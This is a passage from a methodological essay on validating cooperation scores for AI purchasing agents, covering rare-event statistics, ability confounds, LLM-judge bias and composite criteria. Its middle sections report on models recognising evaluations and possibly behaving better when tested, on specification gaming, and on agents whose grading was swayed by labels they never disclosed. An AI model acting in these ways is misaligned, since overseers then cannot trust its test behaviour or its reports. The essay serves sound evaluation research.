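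According to *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, critics argued from such figures that doctors would intrude on many patients who were never going to die by suicide and would be falsely reassured about the patients the model missed. Clinical guidelines then advised against using the models.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, replied that a low predictive value is not a reason to reject a model. They want models to estimate a probability for each person instead of sorting people into high and low risk, and they want researchers to check whether those probabilities match what happens. A prediction's usefulness then depends on what doctors do with it. The paper cites a US analysis in which a programme of safety planning and phone calls would be cost-effective at a predictive value of only 0.07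 percent for suicide deaths, while cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, would need 0.2 percent.

Spittal and colleagues still concluded a year later that the algorithms were not accurate enough for screening or for deciding whom to treat first. Both sides accept the arithmetic and disagree mostly about how much harm a false alarm does, so the answer for AI agents may differ from case to case. When severe conflicts are too rare for a low cooperation score to justify banning an agent, the score could still justify having a person review the agent's larger contracts.

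A test's predictive value also depends on the time window. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*, a model flagged the 5 percent of patients with the highest estimated risk. Of those flagged, 0.19 percent died by suicide within 7 days of discharge and 1.6 percent within 180 days. The flagged group included 41 percent of all suicide deaths in the shorter period and 45 percent in the longer one. The predictive value rose more than eightfold mainly because more deaths occur in six months than in a week. Evaluators comparing two cooperation tests should therefore use the same window for both.

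Violence is more common in the groups researchers have studied, and the predictions look better. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 73 samples with 24,827 people. According to *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, a typical instrument was right in about 41 percent of its high-risk predictions and more than 90 percent of its low-risk ones. High accuracy on low-risk predictions is easy to achieve when most people are not violent.

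### Why AUC looks better than a correlation

Many studies of rare events report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, because it always compares one case with one non-case.

In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the AUC for suicide death was 0.861. Patients with the top 5 percent of scores accounted for 48 percent of the deaths, yet only 0.26 percent of these patients died by suicide within 90 days. These figures imply an overall suicide rate of about 0.03 percent. If the risk scores were normally distributed with the same spread among patients who died by suicide and those who did not, an AUC of 0.861 would correspond to a correlation between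 score and death of about 0.025 at that rate and about 0.61 at a rate of 50 percent.

AUC is better than the correlation for judging whether low-scoring agents are more conflict-prone than high-scoring ones, since a low base rate doesn't reduce it. But it doesn't show how many false alarms the user of the score will face, and an AUC calculated from five conflicts depends on chance as much as a correlation does.

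The AUC can also mislead someone choosing between two versions of a test. *A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* compares improvements in AUC with improvements in average precision, which summarizes the share of correct alarms across all possible cut-offs. The two kinds of improvement had a correlation of 0.89 when half the cases had the event, but −0.09 when 1 percent did. A new version of a cooperation test could therefore raise the AUC for severe conflicts without making its alarms correct more often.

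### Near misses and precursors

One way around these limits is to use a more common event that often comes before severe conflicts as the outcome instead. The hospital could count threats to stop deliveries, or conflicts that a manager ended just before they became severe. It could record how far each incident went using BazaarBench's five stages, which run from considering a bad act to carrying it out.

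If threats occur in 5 percent of contracts, 1,000 contracts per agent will produce about 50 threats, which is enough for a reliable comparison. But threats are a surrogate, so they have to meet Prentice's condition, which here means that a threat is equally likely to lead to a severe conflict whichever agent makes it. Suppose this is false:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats per 1,000 contracts | 50 | 5 |
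| Share of threats that lead to a severe conflict | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 |
| Severe conflicts per 1,000 contracts | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Agent A makes ten times as many threats as agent B, but B has five times as many severe conflicts. A cooperation score that predicted threats very well would rank them in the wrong order for severe conflicts, the outcome that matters.

Fanshawe and Fazel describe the same choice in medicine. Researchers can predict self-harm or suicidal thoughts, which are more common than suicide. But most patients with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and doctors may not act on predictions of an outcome they find less meaningful.

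The evaluator can check part of the assumption by pooling agents. At the assumed rate, forty agents with 1,000 contracts each would have about 40 severe conflicts in total, too few to compare individual agents but enough to see whether most of the conflicts began with a threat. If many did not, threats are the wrong precursor. It also helps to take the incidents from logs rather than operators' reports, because careful operators may report more near misses than careless ones.

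### Severity scales

The evaluator can also split a rare event into a series of more common steps. Suppose 1 in 10 simulated contracts leads to a formal complaint, 1 in 10 of those complaints leads to a suspended delivery, and 1 in 10 suspensions ends with all deliveries stopped. The probability of the worst outcome is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The evaluator runs 200 simulations at each step, restarting from cases that reached the previous step, for a total of 600 runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the estimate is about 37 percent of its value. Simulating complete contracts from the beginning would take about 7,400 runs for the same precision.

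In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this method to excessively long or repetitive answers. They send a model random prompts, keep those that produce the worst answers, generate variations that produce answers at least as bad, and repeat until they reach the severity they want to study. They estimate the probability of answers that severe from the share of prompts kept at each step. They tested ten open-weight models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate.

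Answer length is a natural severity scale, but conflicts have no obvious equivalent. The method assumes that severe conflicts are extreme versions of milder ones. If the supplier's agent stops all deliveries at once because it has misread a cancelled order, no complaint or suspension comes first, and a search that builds on complaints will miss the conflict.

The estimate also depends on the starting situations. Eshra and colleagues found that the probabilities varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and they call their results controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use. This is less of a problem for a validity study than for a forecast, because an evaluator who starts all agents from the same simulated contracts may learn which agents are more prone to severe conflict without knowing the true rates. That holds only if the agents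 would rank similarly in the hospital's real contracts.

### Provoked conflicts

An evaluator can instead put every agent in a situation likely to cause a conflict, such as a shortage in which a supplier has just broken a promise. If 20 percent of the agents then get into a severe conflict, the ceiling for a yes-or-no outcome rises to 0.70. The real rate, however, depends on two things:

conflict rate = how often the agent gets into such situations × how often it then escalates

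The provoked test measures how likely an agent is to enter a severe conflict once provoked, but not how often provocations arise. An agent that bargains so harshly that its suppliers break promises more often would have more conflicts than the test suggests, while an agent that prevents shortages by ordering early would have fewer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

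Williams and colleagues compared tests based on prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour with a simulation of ordinary use, in which a new model answered real, anonymized conversations from an earlier release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54 percent of the time, little better than chance, while the simulation did so 92 percent of the time.

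The simulation's predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale. Each of the 60 data points was one type of misbehaviour in one release, and some types are far more common than others, so the correlation shows that the simulation can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. It is not a validity coefficient across agents, and it doesn't show that the simulation could rank 40 agents whose conflict rates differ by a factor of two. The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was a prediction of 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Overall, it did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release.

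Agents may also recognize a provoked conflict as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from an evaluation or from real use, it identified at least 98.9 percent of the traditional evaluations and mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for evaluations. An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer than it is, especially if it is good at spotting tests.

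Simulating ordinary use avoids much of this problem but can miss rare events. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which a hospital will not have for a commercial agent. In a long negotiation, the weights for successive messages are also multiplied together, and the products can differ so much between runs that a few runs determine the estimate.

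The same results show why a few runs can give the wrong ranking. With a single answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6 percent. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests and Qwen with 64 percent. Harmless changes of wording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an evaluator should provoke a conflict in many ways before comparing agents.

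### Extrapolating from the tail

The last approach uses the most dangerous situations in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst would be among many more situations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate the probability that a model misbehaves in response to each query. This gives more information than a single answer, because a query that has never produced misbehaviour may still have a 0.1 percent chance of doing so. They then plot the ten highest probabilities on a scale where the extremes of many distributions form a roughly straight line, fit a line to them, and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

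Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on 1,000 simulated contracts, and the probability of severe conflict is 0.01 percent for the contract at the top 1 percent and 0.1 percent for the contract at the top 0.1 percent. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−4 and 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, while the number of contracts grew tenfold. The method assumes that this continues:

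| Contracts | Exponent | Predicted probability for the most dangerous contract |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.00 | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.1 percent |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6 percent |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2 percent |

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help with making dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to predict the risk in 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Their forecasts of how many sets would lead the model to choose the bad action were off by a factor of about ten on average, compared with about 10,000 for forecasts that assumed a normal distribution.

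Such forecasts help a developer judge whether a severe conflict is likely in the next 100,000 contracts, but they are much less useful for validating a cooperation score. If the agents' true rates mostly differ by a factor of two or three, a tenfold error in each forecast will hide the differences, and the score will correlate poorly with the forecasts even if the score ranks the agents perfectly.

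The forecasts also require the test contracts to resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues tested growth in the number of queries, up to a thousandfold, but not changes in the kind of query, which would occur if a supplier's agent learned how to provoke the hospital's agent. Because the line depends on just ten values, a different sample of contracts could also give a noticeably different forecast. The evaluator can test for this by drawing several samples for each agent and checking whether the forecasts rank the agents in the same order each time.

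## Checking that the outcome is independent of the test

Rare conflicts can make a good cooperation score look weak. Conversely, a score that doesn't measure cooperation looks valid if something else raises both the score and the outcome. The most likely cause is general ability, since capable agents do better at most things.

### General ability as a common cause

Suppose that an agent's joint surplus depends equally on its cooperativeness and its ability, and that the two are unrelated across agents. If the hospital measures both in standard deviations:

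outcome = (cooperation + ability) ÷ √2

Dividing by √2 gives the outcome a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the rules of the test are complicated, so agents score well mainly by understanding them. The score correlates 0.6 with ability and 0 with cooperation. Its correlation with the outcome is then:

(0 + 0.6) ÷ √2 = 0.42

This is slightly higher than the 0.40 in the hiring example. A hospital that chose agents by this score would get more capable agents, but not more cooperative ones.

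How much ability matters depends on the outcome. The National Research Council reports that among US Marine riflemen who took an aptitude test and later performed infantry tasks under observation, aptitude correlated 0.51 with land navigation but only 0.13 with live rifle fire. Navigation was also the more reliable measure, but after correcting for this the correlations still differ, at 0.60 and 0.19.

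AI agents show the same pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 language models on four safety benchmarks and combined two knowledge tests into a measure of ability. Ability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse there. A cooperation score that mostly measured ability could therefore look valid when checked against completed tasks but tend to rank worse-behaved models higher.

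### Controlling for ability

*Safetywashing* (2024) proposes checking every safety benchmark by correlating it with a general ability score across models. A high correlation suggests that the benchmark mostly measures ability. For a cooperation score, the evaluator can go further and estimate how strongly the score would correlate with the outcome among equally able agents. If *v* is the validity coefficient, *s* the score's correlation with ability and *o* the outcome's correlation with ability, this partial correlation is:

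(*v* − *s* × *o*) ÷ √((1 − *s*²) × (1 − *o*²))

In the example, *v* is 0.42, *s* is 0.6 and *o* is 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71. The product of *s* and *o* is also 0.42, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be.

The partial correlation gives the right answer only if the hospital measures ability perfectly. If its benchmark correlates only 0.8 with the ability that matters, *s* falls to 0.48 and *o* to 0.57, and the partial correlation is 0.21. The score would then seem to predict a little cooperation when it predicts none. Wang, Han and colleagues warn that their two knowledge tests do not cover planning or tool use, both of which a purchasing agent needs.

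With ability held constant, they found no detectable relationship between task success and any of the three safety benchmarks they could test. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they may have missed weaker relationships.

Controlling for ability can also remove part of what the score should predict. An agent that works out that one delivery a month would save both sides money is cooperating by using its general ability. Suppose the score and the outcome both correlate 0.60 with ability and 0.50 with each other. The partial correlation between them, controlling for ability, is (0.50 − 0.36) ÷ 0.64, or 0.22. The hospital's conceptual criterion includes skill at finding such savings, so for the hospital part of the drop from 0.50 to 0.22 is a loss of something it wants to predict. A researcher interested only in willingness to cooperate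 would rely more on the 0.22. Evaluators should report both figures and say which one fits their conceptual criterion.

### Separating willingness from ability by experiment

An experiment can separate cooperation from capability without statistical adjustment. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by the other copies. Sending information cost nothing, and the instructions were to maximize the group's revenue. In one variant, software made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to answer them. In another, software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit finished tasks.

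The table gives each group's output as a percentage of what perfect play would achieve:

| Model | Ordinary version | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |

Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly in the ordinary version, but for different reasons. The o3 agents could do the work but did not send each other what they needed. The Gemini agents shared readily but were poor at asking for what they needed and at finishing the work. A criterion based on total output would hide this difference.

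The o3-mini result is harder to interpret. The agents answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary version, but their output fell when software made the requests. They may have handled the larger number of requests poorly, in which case the middle column measures more than willingness.

Yadav and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.16 between general ability and output. With eight models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

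The hospital could run a similar experiment with two scripted suppliers. One would propose every possible saving, so that the agent only had to agree. The other would accept any reasonable proposal but suggest nothing, so that the agent had to find the savings itself.

### The same judge for the test and the outcome

Evaluators often use a language model to judge transcripts because it is cheap. If the same model judges both the test and the outcome, its biases can make the two sets of ratings correlate. For example, if a bias toward a certain style of writing accounts for 30 percent of the variance in each set, the ratings will correlate 0.30 even if they have nothing else in common.

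*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several known biases of this kind. Language models may favour an answer because of its position, length or emotional tone, or because they recognize it as their own writing.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured the last of these in 20 models. Two other models scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and another model's, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers compared how often a model chose its own answer in both orders with how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

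Seventeen of the 20 models had a significant bias, eight towards their own answers and nine against them. The difference ranged from 31 percentage points in favour for LongCat-Flash-Chat to 23 points against for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that were better at telling good answers from bad ones were not reliably less biased.

These figures depend on the pairs really being equal in quality. The rank correlation between the two scoring models was only 0.66, although their verdicts matched those of three human experts about 80 percent of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

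For a validity study, the direction of a judge's bias matters less than its consistency. If a Claude model judged both the test and the outcome, agents built on Claude might lose points on both, and this alone would make the two sets of scores agree. Replacing one judge with a model from another company would help with self-preference, but both models might still give higher scores to long, polite messages. A better second judge is a person, or a rule that compares promised delivery dates with actual ones.

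### Judges and counterparts who know the score

Language models can make the same mistake as the supervisor who has seen the test results. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a file of questions with four answers each. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four different models. An unbiased grader would have picked each label 25 percent of the time.

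Both agents favoured answers labelled as the work of more capable models. They also had a weaker preference for answers labelled as their own company's. On mathematical proofs, for example, Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26 percent. OpenAI's Codex preferred its own company's label on one of the two sets of questions. Neither agent told the user in any of its 500 gradings that the labels had affected its choices.

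Telling the agents to load only the data appropriate for an objective assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Both were unbiased when told to load only the questions and answers. If a file of deals includes each agent's cooperation score, the evaluator should delete that column before any person or model rates the deals.

Counterparts can also react to the score. If a marketplace displays it, suppliers may offer high scorers better terms or forgive their late payments, which would improve the high scorers' outcomes even if they behave no better. The operator can avoid this by hiding the score until it has collected the outcomes. If the score is already public, the operator could hide it for a random share of deals and check whether its correlation with outcomes is weaker in those deals.

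### Similar simulations and shared wording

When both the test and the outcome are simulations, they may share features that have nothing to do with cooperation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the software records a defection if it can't read a model's answer after one retry. This makes a model that formats its answers badly look uncooperative. If the test and a simulated marketplace both used this rule, bad formatting would lower an agent's results in both.

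The same study keeps the payoffs fixed and varies how the prompt describes the player's personality, the game and the history of play. It runs each version 30 times against scripted opponents and 30 times with two copies of the same agent. An evaluator can check a validity coefficient the same way. If the score correlates 0.60 with an outcome measured using prompts that share the test's wording, but only 0.30 when the prompts are rewritten, about half of the 0.60 probably comes from the shared wording.

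Another check, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, is to measure a second trait in both settings. Suppose the hospital measures both cooperation and risk-taking in a game and in a simulated market, and finds that cooperation in the game correlates 0.45 with cooperation in the market. If cooperation in the game also correlates 0.40 with risk-taking in the market, most of the 0.45 could come from the similarity of the two settings. If the second correlation is 0.05, the 0.45 is much better evidence that the game measures cooperation.

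Simulated outcomes may also lack real stakes. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that a payoff in a prompt is only a number unless it carries over to later interactions and limits what the agent can do next. An agent that gives up points in a game may not give up money from a fixed monthly budget. Comparing two simulations without real stakes can't detect this difference, so at least one outcome should come from actual purchases.

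### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test. This will usually weaken the correlation between their scores and real outcomes if only the test is recognisable. But if the outcome also comes from a simulation that agents recognise, the scores can correlate with it even when they don't predict how agents behave in real use.

Suppose the test and the outcome are both simulations, and 20 of 40 agents recognise simulations. Those 20 average 80 percent cooperation in each simulation, while the other 20 average 50 percent. Within each group, agents' cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and an agent's rate in one simulation doesn't predict its rate in the other. Across all 40 agents, the test and the outcome still correlate 0.50, because the difference between the groups adds a variance of 15², the same as the variance within them.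 In real purchases, where both groups average 50 percent, the test might not predict cooperation at all.

Recent models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as coming from evaluations or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model did best for each of the three companies whose models they compared over time.

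These figures measure what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts also explained 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can recognise a cooperation test should therefore compare the test with real transcripts from the same agent or a closely related one.

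Reading an agent's messages for remarks such as "this looks like a test" is not enough. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models and found a signal in each that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed the test.

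Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a study of open reasoning models in which similar changes had small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that a model can be good at spotting tests without acting on that knowledge, or without being able to control whether it acts on it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the models best at recognising tests change their behaviour most.

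Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. The safest outcomes for a validity study come from records of real deals.

### Outcomes that change once they count

Real records can also stop working as a criterion. Gottfredson uses the term "susceptibility to compromise" for how easily extended use can damage a measure's original reliability or validity. Raters may become careless or lenient, or people may learn the questions in advance. People may also behave differently once they know someone is evaluating them, especially if the results affect their pay. She cites Bartlett's 1983 finding that workers' scores on a measure used for research were sometimes uncorrelated with their scores on the same measure used for appraisal.

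Suppose an agent exploits 20 buyers in 1,000 deals, and ten of them complain. The marketplace then starts ranking agents by complaint rate, so the developer has the agent offer a refund to anyone who seems about to complain. Complaints fall from ten to two per 1,000 deals. The eight buyers who get refunds are better off, but the agent still exploits just as many buyers. Ranking agents by completed deals would similarly reward a developer for making its agent accept worse contracts.

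The agent may also find such shortcuts without its developer's help. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how often models exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Models that put more effort into reasoning did so slightly more often, though the effect varied considerably between models.

Gaming can also create a false correlation between the score and the outcome. If buyers look at both the cooperation score and the complaint rate, developers have a reason to improve both, and large developers have the money to do it. Their agents will then do well on both, and the validity coefficient will partly reflect the developers' budgets.

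The hospital should therefore collect its first outcomes before telling vendors which records it will use. Those outcomes will come from agents that nobody has tuned for the criterion, so the hospital should repeat the study once the criterion has consequences for vendors. It can also audit a random sample of deals each year to check whether the complaint rate still tracks the exploitation that the auditors find.

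### Checks for a pilot

A group of hospitals could check a proposed criterion on 40 agents with 60 deals each before paying for a full study:

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | Correlate the agents' results on odd-numbered deals with those on even-numbered deals | The correlation is close to zero |
| Ability | Correlate the outcome with ability benchmarks, including some for planning and tool use | The correlation is nearly as high as the outcome's reliability allows |
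| Second judge | Have people, or a fixed rule, judge a sample that a language model has judged | The two judges rank the agents differently |
| Audit against records | Compare the outcome with what the agents promised and did in randomly chosen deals | Agents with better outcomes mistreat counterparts just as often |
| Scripted agent | Include an agent that always does the same thing, such as accepting every offer | It beats agents that consider each offer |

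The split-half correlation describes only 30 deals per agent, so the hospitals need the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all 60. If the halves correlate 0.40, the estimate is 2 × 0.40 ÷ (1 + 0.40), or 0.57. The outcome could then correlate with anything else at most about √0.57, or 0.76. If it correlates 0.70 with ability, the correlation corrected for the outcome's unreliability is 0.93, and the outcome is almost entirely a measure of ability.

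The scripted agent guards against a flaw that Wang, Han and colleagues found in R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can recognize unsafe behavior in records of agents' actions. R-Judge's main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

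A pilot with very few agents can be worse than no pilot, because it can show a correlation that disappears when more agents are tested. In the same study, scores on two safety benchmarks had a rank correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Not every warning sign disqualifies a criterion. Low reliability may only mean that each agent needs more deals. A strong relationship with ability is a reason to reject the outcome if the conceptual criterion covers only willingness. But the hospital also wants competent agents, so it might keep the outcome alongside a measure of conduct.

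The audit is different, because more deals cannot fix an outcome that doesn't reflect how agents treat their counterparts. The hospitals should set the limit before seeing any results. For example, they could reject any measure of conduct that correlates less than 0.2 with the audit's findings across the 40 agents. If the true correlation were 0.50, the measured correlation would fall below 0.2 by chance in fewer than one pilot in 50. The hospitals should drop any measure that fails this check, however well the cooperation score predicts it.

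## One combined criterion or several

Suppose several outcomes pass these checks. For each purchasing agent, the hospital has figures for joint surplus, supplier ratings, audit findings and harm to outsiders, and the cooperation score may predict some of them but not others. The hospital can weight these figures and add them into one number, called a composite criterion, or it can keep them separate. A grade average is a composite that makes students easy to rank, but it doesn't show that one of them is excellent at mathematics and failing history.

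### The dispute over a single measure

*An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development* (Dailey, 1990) reviews the long argument among personnel psychologists over whether to use one combined criterion or several. In 1944 Herbert Toops insisted that every worker in a validation study needs one general success score. Brogden and Taylor proposed in 1950 to express that score in money, which became known as the dollar criterion. If an agent saves a hospital $900 on an order but the goods arrive late and cost $300 in staff time, the order counts as $600. Prices set the weight of each outcome, and a dollar counts the same whatever its source. However, many kinds of success have no obvious price.

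Opponents of a combined criterion thought that adding different outcomes together gave a total with no clear meaning. Raymond Cattell pointed out that ten men and two bottles of beer are not the same as two men and ten bottles of beer, though both total twelve. Edwin Ghiselli argued that even simple jobs have no general factor of performance, and in 1963 Marvin Dunnette urged researchers to stop looking for a single measure of success.

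Schmidt and Kaplan concluded in 1971 that supporters of a composite criterion wanted to make good hiring decisions, while supporters of separate criteria wanted to understand what the tests predicted. An employer who keeps the criteria separate still has to choose between applicants, so someone has to weigh the criteria against each other, usually in their head and without explaining how. Schmidt and Kaplan therefore recommended using a composite to make the decision and the test's correlation with each criterion to understand the test.

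The psychologist Patricia Smith disagreed. She thought that an employer who wants a good all-round worker should use a composite criterion, and one with a specific need should keep the criteria separate. *Composite and multiple criteria*, a study of a bricklaying training programme, also found that neither approach was better for every purpose.

For a cooperation score, the case for using both a combined criterion and separate ones is strong, because the same study often has two kinds of reader. The hospital has to pick an agent, and the test's developer needs to know whether the score predicts honesty, skill at finding savings or something else.

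### The correlation with a weighted sum

The composite's validity coefficient follows from the separate ones. Suppose the hospital measures two outcomes in standard deviations, each scored so that higher is better. The score correlates *r*₁ with one and *r*₂ with the other, the outcomes correlate *c* with each other, and their weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂. Then:

correlation with the sum = (*w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂) ÷ √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2 × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × *c*)

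The numerator is the covariance between the score and the sum, and the denominator is the sum's standard deviation. *R/composites.R*, a file in the psychmeta package for the statistics language R, gives the formula for any number of outcomes.

Say the score correlates +0.5 with joint surplus and −0.3 with avoiding harm to third parties. If the two outcomes are unrelated and have equal weights, the result is:

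(0.5 − 0.3) ÷ √2 = 0.14

Agents with high scores create considerably more joint surplus and do considerably more harm to outsiders, but someone who sees only the combined correlation of 0.14 will think that the score predicts very little. A test that correlated 0.10 with each outcome would also get 0.14, although it really would predict very little. With 100 agents, the standard error is about 0.10, so the study couldn't distinguish 0.14 from zero, but it would detect the score's separate correlations with surplus and harm.

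The result also depends on the weights:

| Weight on joint surplus | Weight on avoiding harm | Correlation with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.13 |

A vendor could honestly report 0.31 and a regulator −0.13 from the same data by weighting the outcomes differently. Nobody should choose the weights after seeing the correlations. The weights that give the highest possible coefficient here, 0.58, are 0.5 for joint surplus and −0.3 for avoiding harm, so a criterion that used them would reward agents for harming outsiders. Dailey cites Nagle's 1953 objection that choosing weights this way is validation in reverse, because it fits the criterion to the test.

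A score can also look better against a composite than against any single outcome. If it correlates 0.30 with each of four uncorrelated outcomes, it correlates 0.60 with their equally weighted sum. The higher correlation is useful if the hospital cares about the sum, but it doesn't mean the score predicts any one of the four outcomes well.

Dailey's own study shows how much the weights can matter. He used data on 157 bank tellers who had taken a 20-minute test of handling money and making change. Over the next three months, their banks recorded how much money was left over or missing from their tills, how many such errors they made, how their supervisors rated their ability to give change, and how many customers complained about it. Dailey combined these five outcomes in four ways. In the table, a positive figure means that tellers with higher test scores did better:

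| How Dailey set the weights | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.16 |
| More weight on outcomes that correlate with the others | 0.03 |
| More weight on outcomes that don't | 0.22 |
| Six supervisors of tellers divided 100 points by relevance | 0.13 |

The correlations of 0.16 and 0.22 are statistically distinguishable from zero and the other two are not, so two banks with identical data could have reached opposite conclusions about the test. The results differ because the test, when correlated with each outcome separately, predicted supervisors' ratings (0.27) but not the amounts of money left over or missing.

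Of the four methods, only the supervisors' points reflect how relevant each outcome was, and Nagle considered expert judgement the only defensible basis for weights. Experts may judge the weights differently for different decisions. An organisation may use different weights for promotions than for dismissals, as Texas Wesleyan University's *The Criterion Domain* illustrates. A hospital might put more weight on savings when choosing between two approved agents, and more on honesty when deciding whether to switch one off.

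### Stated and effective weights

The stated weights in a combined criterion often differ from the weights that decide the ranking. Individual Psychometrics' *Composite Scores* explains that when raw figures are added, the outcome with the largest standard deviation has the most influence. Suppose that, across agents, average joint surplus per order has a standard deviation of $20 and supplier ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the hospital simply adds dollars and points, surplus counts 40 times as much as the ratings, and the sum correlates more than 0.99 with surplus alone. The hospital can avoid this problem by dividing each outcome by its standard deviation before adding them.

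Overlap between outcomes causes another. An outcome's effective weight is the share of the variation in the sum that comes from it, including what it shares with the other outcomes:

effective weight = *w* × covariance of the outcome with the sum ÷ variance of the sum

Suppose the hospital gives equal weights to completed deals, joint surplus and honesty. Completed deals and joint surplus have a correlation of 0.8 because an agent needs a deal to create any surplus, while honesty is uncorrelated with both. The variance of the sum is 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6. Honesty contributes 1 ÷ 4.6, or 22 percent, of that variance, and the other two contribute 39 percent each. For honesty to contribute the third that the hospital expected, the hospital would have to raise its weight from 1 to about 1.34.

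The same thing happened to the supervisors in Dailey's study. They gave 41 of their 100 points to the two amounts of money, 32 to the number of errors, and 27 to ratings and complaints. But the two amounts correlated 0.94, so they were nearly the same outcome counted twice. Applying the formula to Dailey's correlations gives effective weights of 51 percent for the amounts, 38 percent for errors, and only 11 percent for ratings and complaints. Ratings were the outcome that the test predicted best.

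Overlap between outcomes is useful when they are meant to measure the same thing. If two auditors' measures of honesty each have a reliability of 0.50 and correlate 0.40, their sum has a reliability of 0.64. If the two measures were uncorrelated, their sum would have a reliability of only 0.50. It therefore makes sense to combine several measures of one quality before deciding whether to combine different qualities.

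Effective weights are useful only if the weights are supposed to express importance. When outcomes are valued in money, their spread should affect the result. If late deliveries cost $300 each but every agent is late equally often, lateness is no reason to choose one agent over another, and it correctly has no effect on how a dollar criterion ranks them. If the agents differed slightly in lateness, dividing by the standard deviation would make those small differences large.

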